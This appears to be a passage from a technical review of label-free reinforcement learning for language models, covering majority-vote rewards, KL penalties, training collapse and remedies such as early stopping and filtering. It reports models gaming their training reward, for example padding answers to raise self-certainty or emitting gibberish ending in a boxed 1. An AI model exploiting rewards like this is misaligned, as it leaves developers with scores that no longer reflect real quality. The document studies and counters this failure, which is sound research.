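This explanation has some merit, since under a weak penalty the current model's votes still determine the label. But the experiment doesn't show that the moving reward is the cause. At β = 0.005, the penalized optimum is close to certainty even for a fixed vote, so the penalty should have little effect in either case. In the theory of He and colleagues, a penalty slows convergence, but at this value of β the predicted slowing is almost zero. They nevertheless present their result as a departure from the theory. Testing the explanation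 would require varying β over a much wider range, once with fixed labels and once with labels from the current model.

A fixed reward can also fail with a KL penalty in place. Zhao and colleagues measured self-certainty with the frozen base model instead of the current model, apparently keeping their default penalty strength β. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable over the same period when the current model was used to compute the reward.

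The best-known study of the penalty under fixed rewards, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), is older than any of these methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label the training data for smaller proxy reward models. They then trained language models on a proxy's scores and tracked the gold and proxy scores separately.

They found that the true score depends on the distance from the initial model, d = √KL(π ‖ π₀), roughly as

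true score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls, even as the proxy score goes on rising. When they added a KL penalty, the model achieved a higher proxy score at a given distance, but its true score at that distance didn't measurably improve. The penalty made training come to rest sooner on the same curve, and they compared its effect to early stopping. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters.

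Later work added detail, including Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed errors. Joarder and colleagues describe the decline of label-free training as the same phenomenon, in which optimizing a proxy makes it diverge from the quality it stands for.

If the penalty works like early stopping, it can help only when it stops the model from changing before accuracy falls. A penalty of 0.005 didn't do this in the longer runs, where the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy peaked within the first 60 steps and then fell to zero. A developer could get more benefit by ending the run at the peak. Finding the peak takes a small set of problems with known answers, because the model's own reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

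## Long training runs with the penalty switched on

Shafayat and colleagues trained an SRT model for 1,200 steps, more than three times as long as Joarder and colleagues' longest run, with a KL penalty to the initial model in the reward. Because they used only one coefficient, β = 0.001, their runs can show that a model collapses despite a penalty of this size, but not whether it would have collapsed sooner without one. They estimate that repeating all their final results takes under 1,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H200s, so a run without the penalty would be feasible for many laboratories.

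### The same penalty on different training sets

Shafayat and colleagues started their main experiments from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and limited its responses to 3,072 tokens. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers. They tested both versions on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems, averaging accuracy over 32 responses to each problem. They then repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model twice as large, with different pretraining and no further training on reasoning tasks.

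| Training set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes | Qwen3-14B-Base on votes |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-12K | About the same gain as with true answers | Stable |
| AIME 1983–2023 | As good as true answers or better, over 10 epochs | Mixed results |
| DAPO, all problems | Rise, then collapse | Collapse |
| DAPO, easiest third | No collapse in 3 epochs | No collapse in the same compute budget |

On the full DAPO set, the 7B model's accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75% of what training on true answers achieved. It then collapsed on all three competitions, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

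β was the same in all of these runs, so the penalty can't explain why some stayed stable and others collapsed. The number of problems alone doesn't explain it either. The 7B model stayed stable on about 12,000 MATH problems, while the smaller model that He and colleagues trained without a penalty collapsed on only 512 DAPO problems.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters because, on hard problems, a model can become consistent more easily than it can learn to solve them. This fits Ding's simulations, in which raising the initial confidence increased the critical number of problems more than fortyfold. A model is usually more confident on easy problems, so a shared drift can overturn fewer of its answers.

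A later version of the SRT paper adds synthetic reasoning tasks. According to its abstract, training on votes at first improves both the votes and the answers, but long training still ends in a "sudden and complete performance collapse". The abstract identifies feedback design as the central challenge.

### What the collapsed model wrote

The paper prints three responses from the 7B model after 1,200 steps. One problem asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. Before training, the model began sensibly by noting that the square root of 2023 is about 44.98. After training, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. (The answer is 8.)

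Another problem was to compute an alternating sum of cubes. The initial model wrote some code and answered 4,046, but the correct sum is 3,159. The trained model wrote "drained", a boxed 1 and two unrelated words. It answered the third problem with a row of slashes and another boxed 1.

The vote depends only on the boxed answer, so the nonsense around it did not affect the reward. The KL penalty was the only term in the objective that depended on the rest of the text, and it was too weak to keep that text coherent.

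### Why the reward and the divergence jumped together

In the training logs, held-out accuracy fell suddenly while the voting reward and the KL divergence from the initial model both jumped. Ding's theory of a shared parameter may explain why these changes happened together.

As long as the model sharpens each problem's own majority answer, the divergence can grow slowly, because the initial model already gave that answer often. Raising an answer's share from 40% to 100% can add as little as 0.92 nats. Both the average reward and the divergence jump when the model starts giving the same answer to many problems where that answer used to be rare. The reward jumps because votes on hard problems had been split, so switching to a shared answer sharply raises agreement. The divergence jumps because the switch replaces responses that the initial model often gave with ones it almost never gave.

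The penalty should also have jumped, but maybe not by much, because the published outputs are only a few tokens long and divergence has little room to accumulate in a short response. The following figures illustrate this, though all except β are invented. They use SRT's estimate of the divergence, which is 12.8 for a token that has become a million times more likely than in the initial model.

| | Before collapse | After collapse |
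|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the response | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average divergence per token | 0.05 | 12.8 |
| Total divergence | 50 | 128 |
| Penalty at β = 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Voting reward | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The average KL per token grows 256-fold, but the total KL grows only 2.6-fold. A log of the average would show a large spike even though the penalty removed only a fifth of the gain in reward. If the model stops writing any reasoning, it loses the length-dependent protection that *Don't Peek at the Answer* describes.

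In this example, a β slightly above 0.005 would cancel the reward gain for a model that writes gibberish, but the model could instead write fluent text that always ends with 1. If the initial model answers 1 in 1% of its attempts, the KL divergence of this strategy can be as little as 4.6 nats, and a reward gain of 0.4 outweighs the penalty at any β below about 0.09. A moderately stronger penalty might therefore change how a collapsed model writes without preventing the collapse.

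The penalty had not repaired the damage by step 1,200 either. The model was still producing nonsense, even though the penalty is all that remains in the update once the votes are unanimous. A likely reason is that the program computes the penalty on responses the model has just generated. If none of the 32 rollouts contains a worked solution, the update can favour the less improbable nonsense but has no good response to reinforce. SRT's form of the penalty may make recovery harder still, because it also pushes down tokens that have become rare.

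### Could a KL threshold stop a run without labels?

The KL divergence can still serve as a warning when the penalty on it is too small to restrain the model. Developers can log it even with β set to zero, although they still have to run the reference model.

In the SRT curves, the 7B model trained on the easiest third of DAPO diverged only slightly more than the model trained on true answers, and much less than the model trained on the full set. A threshold between the divergence levels of the easiest-third and full-set runs would have stopped only the full-set run, which was the one that collapsed.

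Choosing that threshold in advance is harder. In He and colleagues' experiments on dataset size, a run that collapsed had only about twice the divergence of a stable one. The measured divergence also depends on the estimator, response length and whether the program reports a total or an average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's scaling law could locate the peak, but only after someone fits its constants to measurements of true quality.

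A sudden jump in the divergence would be a warning sign that applies across different runs better than any fixed level. A program could save checkpoints regularly, stop training when the divergence starts growing several times faster than before, and return to a checkpoint from before the jump. Restoring a checkpoint undoes the damage, so it wouldn't matter much that the jump arrives together with the collapse. But the restored checkpoint may not be the best one, because in the runs by Wang, Lu and colleagues, the share of correct pseudo-labels was already declining before accuracy dropped sharply.

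Wrong consensus on individual problems would barely raise the KL. Spread over a 1,000-token response, 0.92 nats is less than 0.001 nats per token, which would be indistinguishable from the ordinary drift of a healthy run. A KL alarm is therefore best suited to collapses like SRT's on DAPO, where the text itself degenerates.

Entropy is a less reliable warning sign because it can rise or fall. In the SRT run on the full DAPO set, the model's entropy rose sharply as its text became random. He et al. saw entropy fall during training on votes, faster than during training on true answers. Monitoring only for falling entropy would have missed the SRT collapse.

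Another possibility is to measure how much the answers depend on the prompts. Information theory expresses this as mutual information:

I = H(answers pooled over all prompts) − average H(answers to one prompt)

Here H is entropy. If the model's samples all agree on each of 64 prompts, and each prompt gets a different answer, the second term is zero and the first is ln 64, so I is 4.16 nats. If the answers to half of the prompts change to 1, I falls to 2.43 nats, and if they all do, it falls to zero. The voting reward is at its maximum in all three cases.

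*RAGEN-2* provides some evidence for this kind of measure, though in a different setting, reinforcement learning on multi-turn agents. It describes "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning becomes boilerplate that no longer depends on the input while entropy remains stable. An estimate of mutual information tracked final performance much more closely than entropy did.

According to *RAGEN-2*, when rewards vary little among responses to the same prompt, the task gradient weakens and regularization that ignores the input dominates, which erases differences between responses to different prompts. Unanimous votes weaken the gradient in the same way. But a KL penalty to the initial model should not erase those differences, because the initial model's responses also differ by prompt.

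Mutual information is also an incomplete check, because it would remain high for a model that gave a confident wrong answer to every problem, as long as the wrong answers differed from problem to problem.

### Stopping with a few labels

Shafayat and colleagues tested a simpler stopping rule that uses some true answers. They held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that step. Because accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on all the held-out sets, they concluded that any of these sets could have been used to decide when to stop.

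A set of this size is large enough to detect a collapse but too small to locate the peak exactly. With one response per problem and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, which is much smaller than a fall towards zero. Averaging over several responses per problem reduces the part of that error that comes from sampling responses. The exact timing of the peak hardly matters when the curve is flat around it.

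Early stopping keeps the gains made before the collapse but can't add to them. On the full DAPO set, a model stopped early reaches about three quarters of the result from training with true answers.

It also requires a few labels. Someone with no reliable answers, for example because the problems are beyond human ability, could check only a related set of easier problems. The peaks in the SRT runs agreed with each other, which gives some reason to think this would work, but all of them were on competition mathematics.

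### Training on the easiest third

Leaving out hard problems worked better than stopping early. Shafayat and colleagues ranked the DAPO problems in two ways, by the initial model's success rate and, without needing true answers, by the share of its rollouts that agreed with the majority. They then trained on the easiest third under each ranking.

When trained on either subset, the model improved for three epochs without collapsing and ended up performing about as well as it did when trained with true answers on the entire set. With the same β, removing two thirds of the problems gave a better result than the full set did at its peak. The subsets also worked for Qwen3-14B-Base, even though the rankings came from the 7B model.

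The smaller training set could have helped by itself, and a run on a random third of DAPO would have tested this. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the subset still had about 5,800 problems, and He and colleagues' smaller model collapsed on only 512.

The voting reward rose quickly and settled at around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model didn't learn to exploit the reward because it then had too little left to gain. The arithmetic of RLOO supports this. If 29 of 32 rollouts agree, each of the 29 gets an advantage of only +0.10, compared with +0.52 each if 16 agree. The weak training signal is also enough to explain the low divergence, without any effect from the KL penalty.

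Correct labels probably contributed too. When the initial model usually solves a problem, the majority answer is usually right, so training on it resembles training on an answer key. The ranking by agreement relies on large majorities being right more often than narrow ones.

Three epochs on a third of the problems use the same number of prompts as one epoch on the full set, so the evidence covers a limited amount of training. Shafayat and colleagues say that collapse could still happen in a longer run. The method also assumes that the model can learn enough from easy problems. A model that trained only on problems it could mostly solve would eventually run out of useful ones.

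Self-play is meant to avoid this by generating new problems as the model improves. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a "challenger" model writes questions and a "solver" trains on its own majority answers to them. Wei, Ding and colleagues note that without guidance, the solver's performance can level off or decline from round to round, and that training on difficult or unclear questions can reinforce errors.

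Their filter keeps a question only if the majority answer's share of the votes lies between a lower and an upper limit and exceeds the runner-up's share by a set factor. If that factor were 1.5, a vote of four to three would fail and a vote of four to two would pass. The upper limit removes questions that the solver already answers consistently, whereas the SRT subset kept the problems with the most agreement.

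Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with the filter and a separate model that diagnoses recurring mistakes, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero, an earlier self-play method. Ablations by Wei and colleagues indicate that the filter contributed to the gain. The filter, like the easy subset, improves the labels before training, whereas a KL penalty acts on the model after it has received the labels.

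### Different rewards, different failures

Collapse can take forms other than the gibberish in the SRT run. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Their default setup has no KL penalty, so these runs mainly show what each reward does when little limits the model's drift from its initial state.

| Reward | Failure | Their explanation |
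|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | The reward acts on final answers and leaves individual tokens alone |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline | Comparing each prediction with a uniform distribution sharpens the model less aggressively |
| Sequence probability | Very short responses | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Token entropy | Repetitive text | Predictable tokens lower the average entropy |
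| Average log-probability | Repetitive text | Predictable tokens raise the average |

Majority voting and self-certainty kept the most accurate labels and did not collapse within one epoch. This is consistent with the sudden collapse under SRT, because one epoch in this setup is about 270 steps, and the SRT model was still improving at that point and peaked between steps 400 and 600. A slow decline early in training may be followed by a sudden one later.

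He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would probably fix sequence probability's bias towards short responses. Average log-probability makes this correction, but their own results show that it led to repetition. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has an average log-probability of −0.5, and the model adds 100 highly predictable tokens at −0.01 each. The average rises to −0.255, so the padding increases the reward. The total falls from −50 to −51, so if the reward were sequence probability, the same padding would reduce it by a factor of 2.7.

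A KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing either failure. Short responses have few tokens on which divergence can accumulate. Once repetition has started, each further copy may also add little divergence, because language models tend to give a high probability to continuing a phrase that has already appeared several times, and the initial model would do the same. This may partly explain why β = 0.005 made so little difference to these three rewards.

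The starting model affected the timing of collapse much more. With majority voting, almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were correct by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is the same size but had already trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, and its reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout.

He et al. turned this variation into a test for choosing a base model. They measured the "model collapse step", the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, for seven models from three families. With one prompt per mini-batch, a setting that speeds up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training.

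They describe the test as needing no true answers, but as defined it needs them to compute reward accuracy. A version without true answers would have to detect the collapse another way, such as from a jump in KL divergence or a fall in the variety of answers across prompts. It would also have to work for models that fail by writing very short or repetitive responses.

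## Studies of confident but wrong agreement

A training run can avoid single-answer collapse and still teach the model wrong answers to particular problems. Staying close to the initial model doesn't usually correct these answers, because the initial model usually made the same mistakes. In the example with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, even a very strong KL penalty only returned the model to a state where the wrong answer had the largest share. Any correction has to come from another source, and some experiments suggest that training on other problems provides part of it.

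### One problem at a time

He et al. trained 25 copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, each on a different problem drawn at random from MATH500, for 100 epochs with eight rollouts per epoch. The reward was the average log-probability per token rather than a vote. They tracked whether greedy decoding gave the right answer and whether the rollout with the highest reward was correct.

On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two problems went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. (With only 25 problems, the true rate of change could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

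The correctness of the highest-reward rollout was a good predictor of the outcome. This rollout was usually correct on the two problems that improved, even though the greedy answer started out wrong. On the problem that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong. These runs apparently had no KL penalty, so they don't test its effect. In theory, a penalty would have limited both the two corrections and the new error.

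He and colleagues then tested whether reinforcing an error on one problem harms performance on others. They chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained on each one separately, and tested the model on two problems outside the training set. The model's answers to both test problems went from wrong to right.

However, the test was favourable because it used the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs. The model already tended to score its correct responses to them highest, so almost any training that made it more confident might have been enough to correct its answers. The experiment shows that a model can improve on one problem while becoming more confident in a wrong answer to another, but not how often this happens.

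### A training set of wrong majorities

For a more extreme case, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem from the initial model. They selected 32 problems, nearly all with a wrong majority answer, and favoured those where more than 40% of the responses gave the majority answer. They then trained on these problems with votes among eight rollouts.

At a few early steps, one or two of the votes matched the answer key, since a vote among eight can differ from a vote among 64. After 100 steps, label accuracy was consistently zero and the rollouts were converging on their wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, and the model did not collapse.

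The model may have gained by learning to finish its responses properly, since it can't have gained by learning the right answers to these 32 problems. A vote, like an answer key, gives no reward to a response without a readable answer, so it can reinforce this habit even when the winning answer is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* reports that in a run with true answers, the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps. Qwen models are also known to improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so a control run with random rewards would make the result easier to interpret.

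The default setup has no KL penalty, so this model seems to have stayed stable without an anchor.

### Counting the rewards a wrong vote gets right

Wang and colleagues give an example of what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong vote still assigns many correct rewards. Four people play two-player games, and the problem asks how many games one of them lost. The right answer is 6. Of the eight rollouts, two answered 3, two answered 4, one answered 6, one answered 10, and two gave no answer. The program broke the tie by choosing 3.

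The vote wrongly rewards the two responses that answered 3 and wrongly gives zero to the one that answered 6. It correctly gives zero to the other five, so five of the eight rewards match the answer key. The example He and colleagues give of this effect is a correct minority response that receives zero, but that zero is one of the three errors.

Counting rewards makes the vote look better than it is, though. After GRPO's normalization, the correct response gets an advantage of −0.58 when it should get +2.65, and each response with a 3 gets +1.73 when it should get −0.38. The cosine between the two lists of advantages, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and −1 if they were opposite, is −0.22. In general, if m of G responses give the winning wrong answer and k give the right one, the cosine is

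−√( m·k / ((G − m)(G − k)) )

This is negative whenever at least one response is correct, so the zeros that the vote assigns correctly reduce the damage to the problem's own training signal but don't reverse it.

Wang and colleagues measure the damage by the distance between the two lists, which they call the corrective advantage gap. The table shows both measures for groups of eight.

| Responses with the winning wrong answer | Correct responses | Rewards matching the key | Cosine | Gap |
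|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | −0.22 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −0.77 | 5.33 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 5.66 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 2.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

In the last row, all eight responses give the same wrong answer. The gap is zero because true labels would not help either. They would give every response a reward of zero, leaving GRPO with nothing to reinforce. A true label can directly correct the model on a problem only while the model still sometimes solves it.

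A KL penalty could help here by keeping the model close to its starting point, so that it still produces some correct responses until a better label is available. But the single-problem theory predicts that the penalty would preserve far too few of them at the coefficients people use.

### How errors cancel across a batch

A wrong vote usually misdirects the gradient from its own problem, but training sums the gradients of all the problems in a batch before updating the model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* argues that this sum is what matters. It found that on the 76 wrongly voted problems where the batch update mostly still helped, each problem's own wrong label contributed +0.007 to the cosine between the batch update and the update that problem needed. The other problems contributed +0.075, almost the same as they would have with true labels (+0.074).

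The explanation starts by splitting the update from votes into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s) · G_key + E

G_key is the update that an answer key would give for the same responses, and s is the fraction of G_key missing from the voting update. E is the part of the voting update at right angles to G_key. A positive s acts much like a lower learning rate, so only E changes the direction of training.

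The size of E depends on whether the errors on different problems point the same way. If B vectors have a typical length ℓ and an average pairwise cosine ρ, then

squared length of their sum = B · ℓ² · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ)

With ρ = 0, 256 vectors add up to a length of 16ℓ, because they mostly cancel. With ρ = 0.022, they add up to about 41ℓ. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 0.022 was the average cosine between the gradients from true labels on problems with correct majorities. The voting errors had an average cosine of 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as with a random reward.

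Now suppose a fraction ε of the votes are wrong, and write R for the length of E divided by the length of G_key. Applying the formula to both gives

R² = ε · (ℓₑ²/ℓ_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1) · ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1) · ρ_g)

where the subscript e refers to the errors and g to the gradients from true labels. The table shows R when half the votes are wrong, the two kinds of vector are equally long and ρ_g is 0.02.

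| Problems in the batch | R with unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | R with shared errors (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Unrelated errors fade as the batch grows, even with half the labels wrong. Shared errors don't.

To test this, the paper compared updates computed from votes and from true labels. Even two updates from true labels agree only partly if they come from different problems, with cosines between 0.37 and 0.84, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. The comparison therefore needs a correction:

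corrected cosine = X / √(Y · Z)

X is the cosine between a vote update and a true-label update computed from separate halves of the data. Y is the same cosine for two true-label updates, and Z is the same for two vote updates. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, X, Y and Z are 0.399, 0.438 and 0.362, which give a corrected cosine of about 1.00. The corrected cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested, so votes and true labels moved the model in the same direction on average.

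Confidence rewards did worse because their errors are shared. Intuitor's self-certainty reward had a corrected cosine of 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the effect of response length raised the Qwen2.5-7B cosine to 0.96, so most of the error on that model came from a length preference.

The training runs had no KL penalty. If the account is right, it isn't obvious how a penalty would improve the votes, and early in training it would hold back more useful signal than error.

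### From one update to a whole run

Training on votes corrected some wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, drawing 64 responses to each. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was correct on 13 of those 66 (20%), whereas resampling alone would have corrected about 7%. Of the 68 majorities that were initially right, three became wrong, fewer than resampling alone would produce.

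Training on true labels still gave better results. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-response majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes and to 84.5% with training on true labels. Single-response accuracy rose by about 24 points with votes and 26 points with true labels. Training on votes therefore improved individual responses almost as much as training on true labels did, but it improved the majority answer only about a quarter as much.

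The result also seems to conflict with the single-problem runs, in which wrong answers mostly became entrenched. The difference may be due to how often the model saw each problem. The 26 training steps used 256 problems each, about 6,700 of the 29,000 available, so the model normally saw each problem at most once. He and colleagues' copies returned to the same problem 100 times. A wrong vote has little chance to reinforce itself when the model sees the problem only once, so the batch experiment provides little evidence about repeated training on the same problems.

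Some signs of wrong consensus appeared even in this short run. The gap between the voting reward and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while it stayed at 9 or 10 in the run with true labels. The errors from different steps were also weakly related. Between steps 3 and 11, their average cosine similarity was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gradients from true labels.

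The formula for adding vectors also applies across training steps. With a cosine of 0.030 between errors, the shared part of the error would take about 33 steps to overtake the part that cancels, which is longer than the run. But the useful signal adds up faster. If the cosines for error and signal and the sizes of the updates stayed constant, the ratio of total error to total signal would fall, levelling off at about 27% of its single-step value. The measurements therefore predict no collapse. Voting would fail later only if something changed, such as the errors becoming more alike or the useful signal running out as the model learns. The paper doesn't examine that stage, although it notes that entropy rose sharply after step 15.

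The paper also tested the initial model as a source of labels. At step 20, it took the responses of the model trained on votes and relabelled them with the initial model's majority answers. These answers were right on 33% of the problems, close to the 35% for the current votes, but they produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current votes. This result covers a single update and does not show how long training on such labels would stay stable.

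### Buying labels for wrong votes

Wang and colleagues judge wrong votes more harmful, because masking them was enough to stop the collapse in mathematics. Their runs used each problem twice and lasted about twenty times as long as those in the batch study, so errors that barely matter over 20 steps may do serious damage over several hundred.

Their practical proposal, CARE, obtains true answers for 20% of the problems in each batch. A small classifier estimates whether each vote is right, from features such as the spread of the answers, the length of the responses and the model's internal activations. CARE keeps the votes the classifier rates most reliable, usually for a quarter of the problems or fewer. For the rest, a second classifier estimates the corrective advantage gap. CARE obtains true answers where the expected gap is largest and leaves the remaining problems out of training.

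The table gives average accuracy in percent. In the column for random purchases, the other 80% of problems keep their votes.

| Task and model | Before training | Votes only | 20% of labels, random | 20% of labels, CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
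| Logic puzzles, Qwen3-8B-Base | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

The puzzle runs are more informative about anchoring because all of them used a KL penalty with β = 0.01. When trained on votes alone, the 8B model finished below its starting score. With the same penalty and a fifth of the labels, it scored within two points of what it reached with all of them. The initial model solved only 12% of these puzzles, so staying close to it offered little benefit.

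Labels alone don't explain CARE's advantage, since labeling the same number of randomly chosen examples barely helped. CARE also discards most of the votes. Wang and colleagues found that in mathematics, the simpler selection methods did better when they trained only on the true labels. A few true answers can't compensate for many wrong votes left in the training data.

### Right answers that lose the vote

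A model whose majority answer is wrong may still sometimes produce the right one. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) drew 64 responses to each DAPO problem from two base models. For both models, majority-vote accuracy was far below pass@64, the share of problems on which at least one response was right. Majorities were also much less accurate when fewer responses agreed.

A model can succeed at pass@64 even if it rarely answers correctly. If 5% of its responses to a problem are right, it has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and at 1% the chance is 47%. The gap shows that correct answers are often present, but they may still be hard to recognize.

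RESTRAIN is meant to use these answers without labels. It treats every distinct answer as a possible label, computes the loss for each, and gives more weight to those with more votes. If the most common answer has fewer than three of the 16 votes, it treats all the responses as wrong and makes them less likely. In the problem about the games, where no answer had more than two votes, this rule would make all eight responses less likely, seven of which were wrong.

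Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.0% on six benchmarks before training, 42.2% after training on plain votes, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with true labels. RESTRAIN did better than true labels on the two science benchmarks and achieved about 80% of the gain from true labels on the four mathematics benchmarks.

The method is very sensitive to its settings. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two reduced the average from 51.0% to 42.5%, and raising the threshold to five reduced the average to 43.0%. Yu and colleagues report these comparisons on the same benchmarks as their main results. Someone without any reliable answers would have trouble finding the right settings.

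All runs in the RESTRAIN paper used a KL coefficient of 0.001. Training on plain majority votes still collapsed after about 50 steps, and so did a version of RESTRAIN that used only the majority answer as the label but was otherwise unchanged. The penalty alone therefore did not prevent collapse, and changing how the program used the votes stabilized training.

The initial model did help when RESTRAIN used it to weight the training problems. Each problem's weight depends on how strongly the initial model's responses agreed, and it stays fixed during training. Accuracy kept improving with these fixed weights, but dropped sharply after 1,500 steps without weights. When Yu and colleagues recomputed the weights from the current model during training, accuracy collapsed at around 100 steps.

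The initial model's agreement is thus some guide to which votes to trust. Keeping each problem's weight fixed also prevents the model from raising that weight by becoming more confident in its answer. But a problem on which the initial model was confidently wrong also gets a large weight, so training reinforces that error more strongly than it would a less confident one.

### Checking the winning answer

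Correcting such an error requires information beyond how often the model's answers agree. Chen and colleagues' JURY-RL gets it from formal proof. The method selects the most common answer among the rollouts as usual, but rewards it only if it can be proved correct in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If the check is inconclusive, the method gives that answer no positive reward and spreads a signal that averages to zero over the other answers.

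In the problem about the games, 3 would win the vote. A correct formal version of the problem has no proof that the answer is 3, however many rollouts agree and however confident the initial model was. The method would therefore not give 3 the reward it gets under plain voting.

The check requires translating the problem into Lean, and a proof of a badly translated problem can approve a wrong answer. A failed proof attempt is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because a right answer may be hard to prove. Rejecting 3 also doesn't reveal that the answer is 6, so the model still has to produce 6 often enough for it to win a later vote and be checked.

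## Experiments that freeze the source of the labels

Storing the model's votes before training adds no outside information, but it stops the model from changing its labels as it learns. Computer vision researchers met a similar problem a few years earlier, when they trained networks to agree with themselves. They changed one component at a time in their experiments.

### Two networks that only have to agree

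Self-supervised learning trains an image network on photographs that have no captions or categories. One common approach makes two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colours, and trains the network to turn both into similar lists of numbers. The network can do this perfectly by giving the same list for every photograph. This constant output is useless, and corresponds to a language model answering 1 to every mathematics problem.

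Many methods avoid collapse by also pushing apart the outputs for different photographs. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (BYOL), by Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), does not. In BYOL, a student network sees one version of a photograph and predicts a second network's output for the other version. The table shows the results of different ways of updating this second network, called the target network. Accuracy is the percentage of ImageNet photographs that a simple classifier, using the student's features, sorted correctly into 1,000 categories, so guessing would give 0.1%.

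| Target network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights, never updated | 18.8% |
| Moving average of the student, keeping 99.9% of the old weights per step | 69.8% |
| Moving average, keeping 99% | 72.5% |
| Moving average, keeping 90% | 68.4% |
| Copy of the student at every step | 0.3% |

The random network's features gave only 1.4%, but a student that learned to predict them reached 18.8%, so a student can become much better than a fixed target. The student improved far more when the target slowly followed it, and it collapsed when the target followed immediately.

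BYOL needs a predictor on its student network as well as a slow target. The predictor is a small extra network that predicts the target's output from the student's. Without it, accuracy was 0.2%, even with a moving-average target.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that the moving average isn't essential. Its method, SimSiam, uses the same network for both versions of the photograph. It keeps the predictor and adds an explicit stop-gradient, which treats the target output as a constant when computing an update, so only the predicting side moves towards the other. Accuracy was 67.7% with both the predictor and the stop-gradient, and 0.1% when either was removed.

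SimSiam needs both the predictor and the stop-gradient because each version of the photograph serves as the target in turn. Without a predictor, the two sides are interchangeable, so the stop-gradient only halves the gradient without changing its direction. The predictor must also be on the side that receives the gradient. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports 66.6% accuracy with the predictor on that side and 1% with it on the target side.

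Researchers have only a partial explanation of why these methods work. *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) points out that BYOL doesn't collapse in practice once its two networks converge, although theory would predict it. Grill and colleagues suggest that constant solutions exist but are unstable. The target's weights follow the student's weights instead of moving to reduce the prediction error. Minimizing that error over both sets of weights would lead to collapse, according to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023). If the predictor stays close to optimal, training favours student outputs that carry information about the target, which a constant doesn't. In support, Grill and colleagues found that BYOL reached 66.5% without a slow target if the predictor had a higher learning rate. Chen and He propose instead that SimSiam alternates between two optimization problems,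 one for the network and one for the targets.

### How far the comparison goes

Stored votes correspond to the target network that never changes, and a moving-average teacher corresponds to BYOL's slow target. Plain majority voting is like copying the student into the target at every step. A KL penalty to the initial model resembles pulling the student towards its starting weights while the student still generates its own targets, so it has no counterpart among these target networks.

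The comparison fails for the stop-gradient, because plain majority voting already has one. The program counts sampled answers and treats the winner as given, so no gradient passes through the label, yet SRT still collapsed. In SimSiam, the stop-gradient keeps the two sides from moving towards each other within a single update. But the feedback in voting builds from one update to the next, because an answer that becomes more common wins more of the later votes.

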